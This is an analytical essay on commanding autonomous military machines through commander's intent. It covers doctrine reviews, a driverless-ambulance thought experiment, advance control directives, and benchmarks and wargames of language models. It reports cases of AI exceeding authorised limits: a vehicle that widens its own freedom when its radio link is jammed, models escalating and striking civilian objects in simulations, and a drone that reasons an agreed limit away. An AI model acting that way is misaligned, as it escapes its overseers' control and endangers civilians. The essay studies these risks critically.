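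A machine that selects and engages targets would take over some of these judgments about particular people and places, so a defender of the argument can't dismiss them as a small remainder. The human precedent also supports the third premise less than it first appears. The sergeant's understanding of his commander's intent may explain why the army trusts him with the road, but whether his shot is lawful depends instead on who the man with the rifle is, what he is doing, and what the sergeant could reasonably have known about him.

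## The case for commanding machines through intent

Writers who want to command machines through intent mostly defend the second premise of the argument from precedent, that a machine can relate to a commander's intent as a human subordinate does. In May 2020 Robert Bunker, a security scholar at the US Army War College, tested that premise by asking whether a machine could meet each of the seven principles in the Army's 2019 manual, which include competence and disciplined initiative.

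In a review of Bunker's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Viher (2020) explains how Bunker judged machines against the seven principles of mission command. Bunker thought a machine could be competent, meaning able to do a job effectively, and could accept risk, because software can calculate the likely outcomes of different actions. He ruled out mutual trust because it is partly an emotion and grows out of shared experience. He answered "yes and no" on the other four principles. A machine could share a commander's understanding of the logical aspects of a situation but not the moral ones. It could act on intent, follow mission orders and show initiative only if the problem was clearly defined in mathematical terms, and its decisions would fall further behind a person's as the battlefield became more complex.

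According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2020), Bunker regarded mission command as "solely meant for human-to-human C2" (command and control), because machines feel neither fear nor camaraderie and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice. But the Association of the United States Army, which published the paper, reports that he also wanted "a full-on review" of how autonomous systems would work under the doctrine.

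Some of Bunker's reasons are now out of date. In 2020, when computers had already beaten people at chess, Go and poker, he judged artificial intelligence fit only for simple environments with fixed rules, like those games. Software that accepts open-ended instructions in ordinary language has since become common, so his four mixed verdicts needed reassessing. His verdict on trust depends much less on what computers can do.

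### From "yes and no" to "yes"

Hepworth and colleagues revised the verdicts in 2026, citing recent advances in artificial intelligence among their reasons:

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can gain confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot trust the commander. |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes ("functional confidence") | The machine can hold a working model of the mission, its aims and its limits. |
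| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent supplies the goals and limits that guide the software's choices. |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | An order that gives a result and constraints suits software that works out its own method. |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes ("functionally bounded") | The machine can solve a local problem by combining actions already available to it. |
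| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Machines are good at quantifying risks and their consequences. |
| Competence | Yes | Not assessed | They left this principle out of the comparison. |

Much of the change comes from a lower standard. Hepworth and colleagues agree with Bunker that a machine can't understand a mission as a person does, but they answer "yes" on shared understanding because they require only a model of the mission that is good enough to act on. The "no" in Bunker's verdict on that principle concerned morality, which they largely set aside. They also admit that researchers have neither measured nor defined what machines understand in these teams, so their "yes" seems premature.

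Both papers may overestimate how well machines can handle risk. Software can calculate a danger, but under the Army's principle a commander must also decide that the benefit is worth the danger and answer for that decision.

The lower standard is still defensible because a commander mainly needs a subordinate to act well, and Shattuck's company commanders often failed to infer intent too. An army could also test a machine thousands of times in simulation, with surprises like Shattuck's, before deciding how far to rely on it. It could never do that with a captain.

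### Why command might work where control fails

Meaningful human control requires a person to understand a weapon's actions well enough, and have enough power to intervene, to govern its use of force. Hepworth and colleagues draw on earlier studies to identify four things that definitions of it usually require. Operators must have the training to make informed decisions. They must also have the means and the time to intervene. The system must behave predictably and reliably, and an accountability framework must cover it from design to retirement.

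An army can do most of the work on training, reliability and accountability before deploying a machine. But intervention requires a person with a working link to the machine, and jamming or the speed of events can make that impossible. A commander who has trained with a machine, seen its test results, set its limits and accepted responsibility for its use has arguably achieved most of what control was meant to. Hepworth and colleagues' proposal for meaningful human command builds on that preparation. The commander states an intent, and the machine acts within both that intent and the range of behaviour the army has certified.

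Hepworth and colleagues want designers and soldiers to shape a machine's choices with constraints and preferences that resemble the legal, ethical and doctrinal limits on the commander. They don't claim that anyone could predict everything the machine will do. Armies treat lieutenants in roughly the same way, training them in shared rules and accepting that some of their decisions will be surprising. Hepworth and colleagues also expect robots to have an equivalent of rank that shows which missions each one is fit for. A newly certified machine might then receive narrower authority than one with a long record, much as a cautious commander gives an untested lieutenant closer direction.

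A commander can also accept risks with a machine that he couldn't reasonably ask a person to take, including waiting longer to see whether a man with a raised rifle means to fire. This strengthens the case for arming machines. The sergeant at the roadblock had to weigh the life of a possible policeman against the lives of his own soldiers. If he had sent an unarmoured robot forward, he could have told it not to shoot back, and at worst he would have lost the robot.

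### The wounded soldier and the fallen tree

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional driverless ambulance. In their story, a loitering munition, a drone that circles before diving on a target, hits an armoured vehicle and wounds a soldier nearby. The soldier is unconscious and needs surgery at once, but enemy air defences make sending an aircraft too dangerous. The commander chooses a driverless ground vehicle because a conventional evacuation would take more soldiers out of the fight.

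He gives the vehicle its mission aloud, and it offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy could easily spot the vehicle and might direct more fire at the rest of the unit. The second runs under trees and carries a moderate risk of detection, but debris often blocks it. The third is well hidden but steep and slow, and could drain the vehicle's energy. The commander sees each route's estimated travel time, exposure and chance of a breakdown. He tries different speeds and sensor settings, then chooses the route under the trees.

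The commander's order tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, within the time allowed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time, it must notify him and make a recommendation. The vehicle repeats the mission back to him, as a lieutenant would in a back-brief.

The ground is unusually dry, and the vehicle raises so much dust that it slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 or 3 per cent to the journey, and the commander agrees with the decision when he hears of it. The vehicle then reaches the fallen tree, where the 7 per cent detour would keep it hidden but put more strain on its machinery. When its first message fails, it sends a second, reporting that it is in a communications dead zone and is going ahead immediately. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle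 is partway round the detour, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

The story shows how the parts of the proposal would fit together. The commander used his time with the vehicle to settle a plan, a priority and when to report, and the vehicle relied on all of these after he lost contact. But Hepworth and colleagues describe the vehicle's capabilities as fictional, and they wrote both the problem and its solution. They could as easily have written a version in which the detour leads into a minefield. They nevertheless use the story as a basis for revising Bunker's verdicts. A thought experiment can show that the idea of a machine using initiative within a commander's intent is not contradictory, but someone would have to build and test such a machine to show that it works.

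The task also requires no lethal judgment. Bad driving could kill the patient, but the vehicle never has to decide whether a stranger is an enemy or a farmer. The aim throughout is to get the soldier into surgery, whereas the column's diversion left the lieutenant guarding a bridge that it no longer needed. Hepworth and colleagues say their approach applies to autonomous weapons and every other military use of artificial intelligence, but the example tests few of the difficulties that weapons would add.

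### Initiative or disobedience?

Taken literally, the order required the vehicle only to notify the commander and make a recommendation. It tried to do that, so it hardly disobeyed. But Hepworth and colleagues treat the 5 per cent as a limit on the vehicle's authority. They call the detour "originally unapproved", have the commander note that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold, and count its decision as disciplined initiative, though a critic could call it disobedience.

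If the vehicle were a lieutenant out of radio contact, Army doctrine would support the paper's argument. The breach was also tiny. On an hour's drive, the difference between 5 and 7 per cent is just over a minute, and few commanders would complain about that.

The critic has a stronger objection to what happened when the link failed. The vehicle normally had to consult its commander about any detour longer than the limit allowed, but it gave itself more freedom when it couldn't reach him. An enemy could therefore loosen the limits on the vehicle by jamming its radio. Hepworth and colleagues call this response to a lost link a "failsafe-mode action", but engineers normally use that term for something that becomes more restricted when a part fails, like a lift whose brakes lock when the cable breaks.

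That may be tolerable for an ambulance. Suppose instead that the vehicle carried a mortar and the limit was the sergeant's rule about fire near houses, which still applies when the radio is dead. An armed machine designed like the ambulance would need to treat the two limits differently, accepting the extra minutes but never breaking the rule about houses. Hepworth and colleagues say that machines must stay within legal and ethical guardrails, but the vehicle in their story never faces a situation where breaking one would serve its purpose better. The story therefore doesn't show how the software would recognise a limit it must never break.

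People may also see more judgment in a machine than it has. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a driverless supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its programming gives extra weight to familiar data when it picks a beacon to follow. The soldiers might think it had bonded with him and treat it like a military dog. A commander who saw the ambulance take the right detour could make the same mistake and conclude that it had understood him.

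### Writing intent for a machine

To put such a mission into practice, according to Hepworth and colleagues, an army would need to encode the commander's intent, the constraints and the available actions in a form that software can use. The ambulance's order already contains the main ingredients:

| Ingredient | In the ambulance's order | What software could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The soldier is in surgical care. | Check whether a plan ends there. |
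| Constraints | Exposure stays within normal limits, and added time stays under 5 per cent. | Discard plans that break a limit. |
| Priority | Concealment comes before speed. | Rank the plans that are left. |
| Reporting triggers | Exposure rises too high, or a detour takes too long. | Send a message with a recommendation. |

At the fallen tree, no plan passed every check. The hidden detour took too long, and the vehicle could not go faster without becoming too visible. If software treats both limits as absolute, it finds no solution and stops. Programmers usually deal with this by making some constraints hard and others soft. The software must always obey the hard constraints, but breaking a soft one only adds a penalty, and it looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty. If the penalty for exposure is larger than the penalty for delay, it chooses the hidden detour.

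The vehicle's apparent judgment could therefore have come largely from a ranking that its commander supplied. But he told it only to prefer concealment within the time allowed, and didn't say what to prefer beyond that limit. The software had to infer this from the purpose of saving the soldier, unless a programmer had already made the time limit a soft constraint. A programmer may thus decide, years before the battle, which of a commander's limits the vehicle can exceed.

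Software also needs definitions of the words in an order. Hepworth and colleagues suggest an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. If a commander says "keep away from the village", the ontology has to record that a village is an area, that keeping away is a relation between the area and a route, and perhaps who may lift the restriction. They propose Onto4MAT, which Hepworth and others published in 2022 for mixed teams of people and machines. It represents decisions, roles, effects, constraints and justifications, and is meant to carry information both ways, so that the machine can explain itself in the same terms as its orders. They also point to JSwarm, a compact language for guiding robot swarms, with a structure taken from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language.

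Civilian engineers already have a method of this kind for computer networks. An operator states the result the business needs, and software translates it into technical policies and keeps checking that the network complies. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes extending the method to all of a company's information systems. Its example of an intent is to keep customers' payments working throughout a sales promotion. One layer of software turns this into service commitments, another makes the plans, and a third uses the system's logs to check that the intent is being met.

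The parallel is more encouraging about translating intent for machines than about checking whether they have fulfilled it. A company can see within seconds whether payments are going through. An army can measure a vehicle's delay to the minute, but it has no comparable measure of whether a crossing is secure, and an enemy will try to falsify the sensor readings.

Devitt (2023), an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, considers what a commander might specify to an artificial intelligence, including the type of task, an objective such as securing a building, mapped areas, lawful targets, protected objects, and a constraint of no harm to civilians. She compares this to prompting an image generator. A designer at *Cosmopolitan* tried hundreds of phrases before one produced a suitable astronaut for the magazine's cover. A commander could not do that in battle, but could try hundreds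 of versions in simulation beforehand.

Intent has the practical advantage of being short. *From Tools to Teammates*, an Australian Army paper on teams of people and machines, reports that the army's digital combat radios can realistically carry only about two kilobytes a second except at very short range. That is far too little to supervise a vehicle by video, but enough to send a changed priority or approve a detour. The same paper found that officers still communicated by voice when fighting because digital messages were too slow and inflexible, and that a voice also conveys emotion and intention. A machine that received only text would miss those cues.

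Soldiers' attention is limited, as is bandwidth. US Indo-Pacific Command has described a US Army research programme, Command of Robotic Systems, that aims to bring robots into the "intent, trust and understanding cycle" so that soldiers don't spend most of their attention operating them.

### Devitt's advance control directives

Hepworth and colleagues credit Devitt with introducing the term "meaningful human command", but she uses it for a different idea. Her chapter, *Meaningful Human Command*, is mainly about time. Some machines, such as software that counters a cyberattack, act too fast for a person to follow. Others, such as an uncrewed submarine on a long surveillance patrol, do so little for so long that anyone watching stops paying attention. And no one can follow every member of a large swarm at once. Devitt therefore wants commanders to do their thinking in advance.

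Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The practice emerged in the 1970s, when people near the end of life wanted to refuse treatments such as tube feeding. An advance control directive would similarly record what a machine may and may not do while nobody can reach it.

A commander would prepare the document with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would run the machine through many scenarios, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones so people could judge each decision at a comfortable pace. The document would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions it can handle, the missions it may carry out and the legal obligations that apply. It would also set out the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, and divide responsibility between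 the commander and the manufacturer.

Commanders would also have to plan for inaction. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission should help a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard, even if doing so reveals its position. A commander who leaves this out of the directive has probably still made a decision about it.

During the mission the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, carry out only the authorised response and hand over its records once contact resumed. At the fallen tree, a vehicle under such a directive could take the long detour only if its planners had foreseen a blocked road with the radio out and approved a longer delay in that case. Otherwise it would have to follow whatever fallback they had written, which might mean stopping with the wounded soldier aboard. Hepworth and colleagues would instead let the vehicle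 decide what to do based on its purpose.

Despite its name, Devitt's proposal is close to detailed command with many branches. She expects orders for machines to be more analytical than orders for people, with far more options and decision paths. Such a directive satisfies the modest reading of the second premise, since the machine stays inside set limits. It doesn't address the demanding reading or the objection that a machine can't reinterpret an order when circumstances change.

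This makes it easier to see who authorised what, but a machine under a directive can adapt only in ways its planners foresaw. Devitt herself cites Moltke's warning that no plan reaches with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster, and concludes that autonomous systems need to be agile too.

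Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia and elderly New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. But Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because clinical conditions near death change quickly and few conversations cover enough possibilities. She tells anyone planning to use autonomous systems in war to take this evidence seriously. But she argues that acceptable planning may still be possible for a small set of functions, because an army can limit what a machine does, whereas a hospital can't limit an illness. That is plausible for a torpedo sent to disable a particular ship, one of her less controversial examples. It is much less plausible for a machine searching a town, where the people it meets may act unpredictably.

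The analogy has another weakness. Devitt considers the objection that a commander, unlike a patient, isn't risking his own body, and replies that he risks legal liability and moral injury, the lasting distress of having been responsible for a wrong. But a patient's directive has authority because it concerns the patient's own treatment, whereas a directive for a weapon concerns what will happen to other people, who haven't agreed to it. The commander's directive may show that he thought carefully, which matters to his responsibility, but it isn't anything like a patient's consent.

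The demand for good information does carry over from medicine. Doctors give less weight to a directive based on a single casual conversation, and Devitt argues that a commander who was given only some of the facts could not be morally responsible for the directive he signed. She also argues that if using a weapon is justified in a particular case, it should have a directive that sets out the justification for others to examine. She doesn't argue that any particular use is justified, and Australia, her case study, has not adopted the idea.

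### Officers who would apply it to lethal weapons

Eight days before Bunker's paper appeared, Michael (2020), a US Air Force major writing at an Army staff school, took a more hopeful view of the same seven principles. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he called them "a wise approach" to using autonomous weapons. He argued that every American service already understands mission command, so designers should make the weapons compatible with it.

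In his account, the commander's intent and mission orders state how much risk the commander will accept, and so determine how much initiative the weapon gets. He expects that when machines replace soldiers, fewer of the commander's own troops will be in danger, and the main remaining risks will be harm to civilians, escalation and mission failure. A commander weighing these risks might give a weapon very little freedom near a town or a neutral border and much more in the open ocean.

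Michael distinguishes weapons on a "short tether", which work closely with a person, from those on a "long tether", which operate for long periods with little oversight. The operator of a short-tether weapon can understand the commander's guidance and apply it for the machine, but the army must program a long-tether weapon with mission orders, intent, rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The weapon also needs sensors that can identify targets and assess likely harm to civilians, and the logic to judge whether an attack is legal. Michael cites a 2017 paper for a military law school in which Lieutenant Colonel Adam Cook argued that such programming could help put a weapon under meaningful human control. Cook's other factors for such control were how long the weapon runs without oversight and where it operates.

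Michael's examples rely heavily on location. One is an uncrewed American vessel designed to track submarines for months over thousands of kilometres of sea, where it is unlikely to meet a civilian submarine. Another is a South Korean sentry gun in the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea, where few civilians go. South Korea says that a person must supervise the gun, although Michael notes that some documents describe it as fully autonomous. In both cases the commander removes most of the hard judgments in advance by choosing where to put the machine. These are good examples of delegation within fixed limits, but they provide little evidence that a weapon could apply a commander's intent among civilians.

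Michael seems to recognise the difficulty. He writes that people are more likely than machines to grasp guidance that isn't "easily programmable", and that frequent human involvement makes bad results less likely when the unexpected happens. A long-tethered weapon would lack that help, often in the situations where the guidance was hardest to program.

Other American officers apply mission command to artificial intelligence without making the machine a subordinate. A paper summarised by Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, proposes that senior commanders delegate to human operators who use AI to act faster. These operators would be "on the loop", meaning that they supervise the system and can step in, and they would need a rigorous education in the biases and gaps of its algorithms. Under this arrangement, a drone could show the lieutenant at the bridge that the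 trucks were turning towards the ford, but she would still decide whether to follow them and whom to shoot when she got there.

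## Whether a machine can reinterpret intent when circumstances change

When the lieutenant at the bridge heard that the column had gone to the ford, she could change her task because she knew its purpose. The main objection to commanding machines through intent is that a machine can't do the same. It has three steps:

1. A commander's intent guides only those who can revise an order in the light of its purpose.
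2. A machine acts on what people encoded in it beforehand, and that encoding stays fixed during the mission.
3. So a machine follows instructions, even if its designers call them intent.

The first step is nearly true by definition. Armies write intent statements for when the plan no longer fits the situation, so a subordinate who can never leave the plan has little use for one. Intent can also help someone choose a method while the plan still holds, but a list of priorities would do that about as well.

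The claim about fixed encoding is harder to assess, because a fixed program can still respond to new events. A car's navigation software doesn't change during a journey, yet it finds another route when a road closes. The objection needs the narrower claim that the machine receives a substitute for the commander's purpose, such as a type of vehicle in a certain area before a certain hour, and cannot detect when attacking targets that fit this description no longer serves the purpose. This is plainly true of some weapons in service. It is much less certain for software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can process the purpose itself if someone writes it down.

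Annett and Giordano (2025) write in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that present systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent". The two works they cite for this claim date from 2020, before the current generation of language models. Both authors work at the US National Defense University, and they want a person to approve every engagement. Benjamin Jensen and Major General Jake Kwon are more hopeful in War on the Rocks. They think a soldier could give an autonomous swarm an objective, its wider purpose and any limits, as long as the algorithm and the soldier had "a common set of contextual reference points". They want the Army to collect these reference points as data, partly from new kinds of exercise. The condition may be hard to meet, because most of what the lieutenant shared with her commander was implicit.

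### A surrender, a ceasefire and a vehicle on the bridge

Suppose the battalion plans to attack over the bridge at first light. The evening before, the company commander launches a drone that can circle over the far bank for most of the night. Its order is to destroy enemy armoured vehicles there so that the battalion can cross. Jamming then cuts the link, and nobody can call the drone back.

Before dawn, some enemy crews might surrender and stand beside their vehicles with their hands raised. The two governments might agree on a ceasefire from midnight. Or an enemy vehicle full of ammunition might break down in the middle of the bridge, where a hit would probably bring down the span that the battalion needs. In each case, the drone would have to detect the change, infer what the commander would now want, and have permission to act on that inference.

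| Change | What the drone must detect | What the commander would now want | What permission it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews surrender | People near the vehicles, and the meaning of their gesture | No attack, though the law forbids one whatever he wants | None, because nobody could authorise the attack |
| Ceasefire at midnight | An agreement announced over channels it can't receive | No attack | To treat its order as lapsed |
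| Vehicle on the bridge | Where the vehicle is, and what an explosion would do to the span | To keep the bridge and deal with the vehicle some other way | To pass over a target that fits its order exactly |

The surrender requires hardly any reinterpretation. A drone with a good camera and software trained to recognise raised hands could respond correctly without processing the commander's purpose. It wouldn't need new permission to hold fire, since the ban on attacking people who have surrendered applies to every order. The difficulty is seeing them at night from several hundred metres up, when some may be inside or behind a vehicle.

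The difficulty with the ceasefire is instead that jamming keeps the news from the drone. Anyone who learned of the ceasefire would know what the commander wanted. The lieutenant with a dead radio would miss the news too, at least at first. She might suspect something if the shelling stopped at midnight and enemy soldiers started walking about with torches, even though nobody had told her to watch for torches. A machine could make the same guess only if its sensors picked up such signs and its software could connect them with the possibility of a ceasefire.

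Only the vehicle on the bridge requires the kind of reasoning that led the lieutenant to the ford. The drone has correctly identified a lawful target that matches the order. The attack would be wrong solely because it would conflict with the reason for the order.

### Weapons with a fixed target profile

A target profile is a stored description, such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signal, that a weapon compares with its sensor readings. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, gave Schneider a common example in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot who believes an enemy radar is ahead launches a missile. After a certain distance the missile switches on a seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and Horowitz points out that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital.

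If the drone over the far bank works like this, it fails in all three cases. It does not check for raised hands, it cannot receive news of the ceasefire, and a vehicle on the bridge matches the profile as well as one in a field. The objection is correct about such a weapon, which follows the commander's instruction without taking its purpose into account.

Engineers can program the drone to hold off when it detects people outside a vehicle, to avoid a zone around the bridge, or to stop attacking at a set hour, but each check covers only a change that somebody foresaw. A commander who remembers that the battalion needs the bridge will draw the zone, but the one in the earlier example forgot to mention the bridge even to his lieutenant. Developments Today summarises a proposal, published in Breaking Defense, to build commanders' preferences into software before it generates any options. The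 summary includes the caveats that intent can be ambiguous or contested and that battlefield conditions can change. Earlier encoding would help with ambiguity, because the staff would have time to ask the commander what he meant. It would slightly worsen the problem of changing conditions, because more time would pass between the encoding and the attack.

How much a machine's ability to reinterpret intent matters depends largely on how long the weapon operates. Little can change during the few minutes a missile is in the air. The drone circles for most of a night, and in those hours crews might surrender or governments might reach an agreement. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses the problem by requiring each engagement to stay within a time frame and area consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions.

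The Blaze's opinion column *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* argues that commanders can manage the remaining risk with the weapons control statuses they already use for air defence. In its Taiwan Strait scenario, with large enemy warships and few civilians, an autonomous weapon could operate under weapons free or weapons tight. In central Tehran it would be under weapons hold, and a person would have to authorise each attack. The column claims that a machine's lack of contextual judgment matters only where it is hard to tell a legitimate target from a civilian one.

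Using autonomous weapons only in simple environments, such as open water, reduces mistakes about what a target is, but does much less to prevent mistakes about whether the commander still wants it destroyed. A warship is easier to identify on open water, but it looks the same an hour after a ceasefire as it did an hour before, and sinking it then could restart the war. A commander might also want a particular ship left alone because its captain is negotiating to hand it over, or because it is towing a damaged ferry out of the area.

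### Systems built on language models

A language model can receive the drone's order as an ordinary sentence, including the words "so that the battalion can cross". If someone then typed in that an enemy vehicle full of ammunition had stopped on the bridge, a current model would very probably advise against hitting it there, even though no programmer had written a rule about vehicles on bridges. The model's encoding is fixed in the sense that its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, would stay the same throughout the mission. But its advice would depend on the stated purpose, which would be impossible if the objection were correct.

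Researchers can measure how often the model's output matches what the commander would want, and the people near the bridge will care more about that than about whether the model understands. Critics may well be right that it only calculates which words are likely to follow, and that this isn't understanding.

A model can also reason only about the information it receives. If the drone's image software reports only "armoured vehicle, 96 per cent" and a map reference, the model can't take into account that the crew have their hands up. Better reasoning about intent won't help unless the sensors and their software pass on the right details, including some that nobody thought relevant beforehand.

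Military use of these models for planning is fairly recent. In 2024 Goecks and Waytowich presented COA-GPT, which used language models to develop courses of action faster. A later design, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), starts by extracting the specified tasks and the intent of the commanders one and two levels up from the text of the higher unit's operation order. For a brigade, these would be the division and corps commanders. The system then has to derive "inferred tasks", which commanders normally identify with their own judgment. The extraction would work only if someone had written down the higher purpose, which was rare in the intent statements Klein collected.

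### A test of planning from higher intent

The closest test so far is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026). It tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the stage of planning in which a staff works out what its superiors want, which tasks follow from that, and what it still needs to know. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises. For each crisis, a model received ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and the commander's guidance, and had to write a brief of up to 3,000 words. The documents were deliberately incomplete, and some of their figures conflicted.

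Experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs. Some described a conclusion a good brief should contain, and others a mistake it should avoid. Another language model marked the briefs against these requirements. On a sample, its marks agreed only moderately with those of four qualified military planners, about as well as the planners agreed with one another.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Performance fell as the task required more inference:

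| What the requirement tested | Share that the models passed |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
| A conclusion that combined several facts | 49% |
| A judgment that no document stated | 33% |
| The higher mission and intent | 66% |
| Decision points, and places to watch for them | 38% |
| Information the commander would need for his decisions | 31% |

The models were therefore much better at stating a superior's purpose than at working out what it would require later. In one scenario, American forces protect Cuban civilians while planners prepare for regime change, which the US leadership has not approved. The brief had to recognise the tension between these two tasks and keep them apart, since mixing them would support the accusation that the rescue was a pretext for invasion. It also had to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the Cuban regime. In one brief, Claude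 Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for releasing evidence of the killings in another, but never connected either to protecting civilians.

About 60 per cent of the missed conclusions were absent from the briefs, and fewer than 2 per cent involved incorrect or unsupported content. A planning staff may be able to repair an omission easily, because someone can read the brief and ask about the gap. The drone would have nobody aboard to do this. If its software did not account for what an explosion would do to the bridge, it would carry out its order as written without detecting any need to rethink it, like a lieutenant who stays at the bridge until eight.

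Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test reinterpretation directly, because the documents stayed the same throughout and no model had to abandon a plan after new information arrived. They also had no human comparison, because a staff would need a week or more to write each brief, so nobody knows whether people would have reached 62 per cent. Shattuck's results for company commanders aren't comparable, because he used a different task and measure. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which is also helping to build Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning system based on language models, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025). The company therefore has an interest in the subject, though these results would do little to promote its product.

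### What language models do in wargames

A wargame unfolds turn by turn, so it tests responses to changing circumstances more directly than a planning exercise does. But the models usually play national leaders or whole countries. They have no superior whose intent they must serve, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a machine would behave as a subordinate.

In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed. In Payne's own experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted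 its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won every time and GPT-5.2 never won. When the scenario set a deadline, Claude's win rate fell to 33 per cent and GPT-5.2's rose to 75 per cent. Each model played only twelve games against its rivals, so these percentages are based on very few cases. Still, the reversal suggests that an army could test a model thoroughly under one set of conditions and be badly wrong about how it would behave under another.

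No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. If a model on the drone had the same tendency, it would do badly in the surrender and ceasefire cases, where the right response is to stop. But Payne gave his models the role of leaders trying to win, and they might behave quite differently as subordinates whose orders specified when to stop.

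Drinkall studied targeting in 90 simulated crises across three regions, using GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. His measure of the civilian casualties the models would risk rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

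These models adapted to the crisis partly by accepting more harm to civilians, although a commander might have wanted them to change the plan and keep the limits on such harm. All three models are now old, and Drinkall used the commercial versions. He doesn't claim to predict how a version modified for military use would behave.

Skill at a wargame also varies with the situation. In one scenario reported in *WGSR-Bench* (2025), an agent based on a language model won every game against the standard computer opponent playing blue and none against the one playing red. The scenario may have favoured red, but a commander who had seen only the games against blue would have greatly overestimated the agent.

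### Ramos and the wrong location

The objection would keep some of its force even if machines improved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) argues from his own experience that close ground combat requires a kind of judgment that computers can't supply. In August 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. They were twenty hours into a firefight, had taken casualties, and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it.

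Ramos authorised them to fire, and they attacked the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos had air support, working radios and elite soldiers, and every source of information he had agreed.

He concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, because "AI computes; it does not judge". His best illustration is a child crouching beside a road, who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers use the context, the child's behaviour and social cues to decide which. A computer, he writes, compares an array of pixels with patterns it has learned. He disagrees with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and others who believe that more data and computing power will close this gap.

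But human judgment failed on the ridge, and Ramos accepts that AI systems combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. His mistake had little to do with intent, since he knew what his commander wanted. He was wrong about who or what was at the location, so the problem, as in the surrender case, was detection. A machine with the same reports would probably have made the same mistake, but one with better sensors might not have.

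*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Military Decision-Making Process* makes this reply more generally, acknowledging that a machine may misunderstand a command or meet unforeseen conditions but adding that such misalignment "is first and foremost a human/human problem". Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, likewise challenges critics who assume that machines can never comply with the laws of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. The ridge in Khowst is one example of human understanding achieving little.

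*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a response to Heller, argues that doubts about machines don't depend on faith in human goodness. People designed the laws of war around human capacities and limits, so the law, though flawed, may suit flawed people in a way that it doesn't suit machines. The rule on surrender could be an example. It gives little detail on what counts as giving up, because soldiers on both sides can usually recognise it, even when they don't share a language. A machine would need either the same ability or a much more detailed rule.

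Test results partly support Ramos, since the models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested did worst on judgments that no document stated. Giving five of the models more computation for reasoning changed their scores by at most 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, and not always for the better. But GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than the older GPT-5.4, so the gap may narrow as models improve. The results give an army good reason not to rely on current models where a decision depends on inferring what someone means to do, but they don't justify Ramos's claim that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgment.

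Ramos limits his argument to ground combat and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Like the column on the Taiwan Strait, he focuses mainly on identifying targets. But even in those environments, such a weapon could fail to register that a ceasefire had begun.

### Adaptability and predictability

If a machine could reinterpret intent well, the company commander could no longer tell from its order what it would do. The drone with a fixed profile is predictable, because it will attack any armoured vehicle it finds in its area, including the one on the bridge. A drone free to reason about the purpose might spare the bridge, but the same freedom might lead it to conclude that destroying a farmhouse overlooking the road would make the battalion's crossing safer, or that an agreed limit had lapsed because the situation had become desperate.

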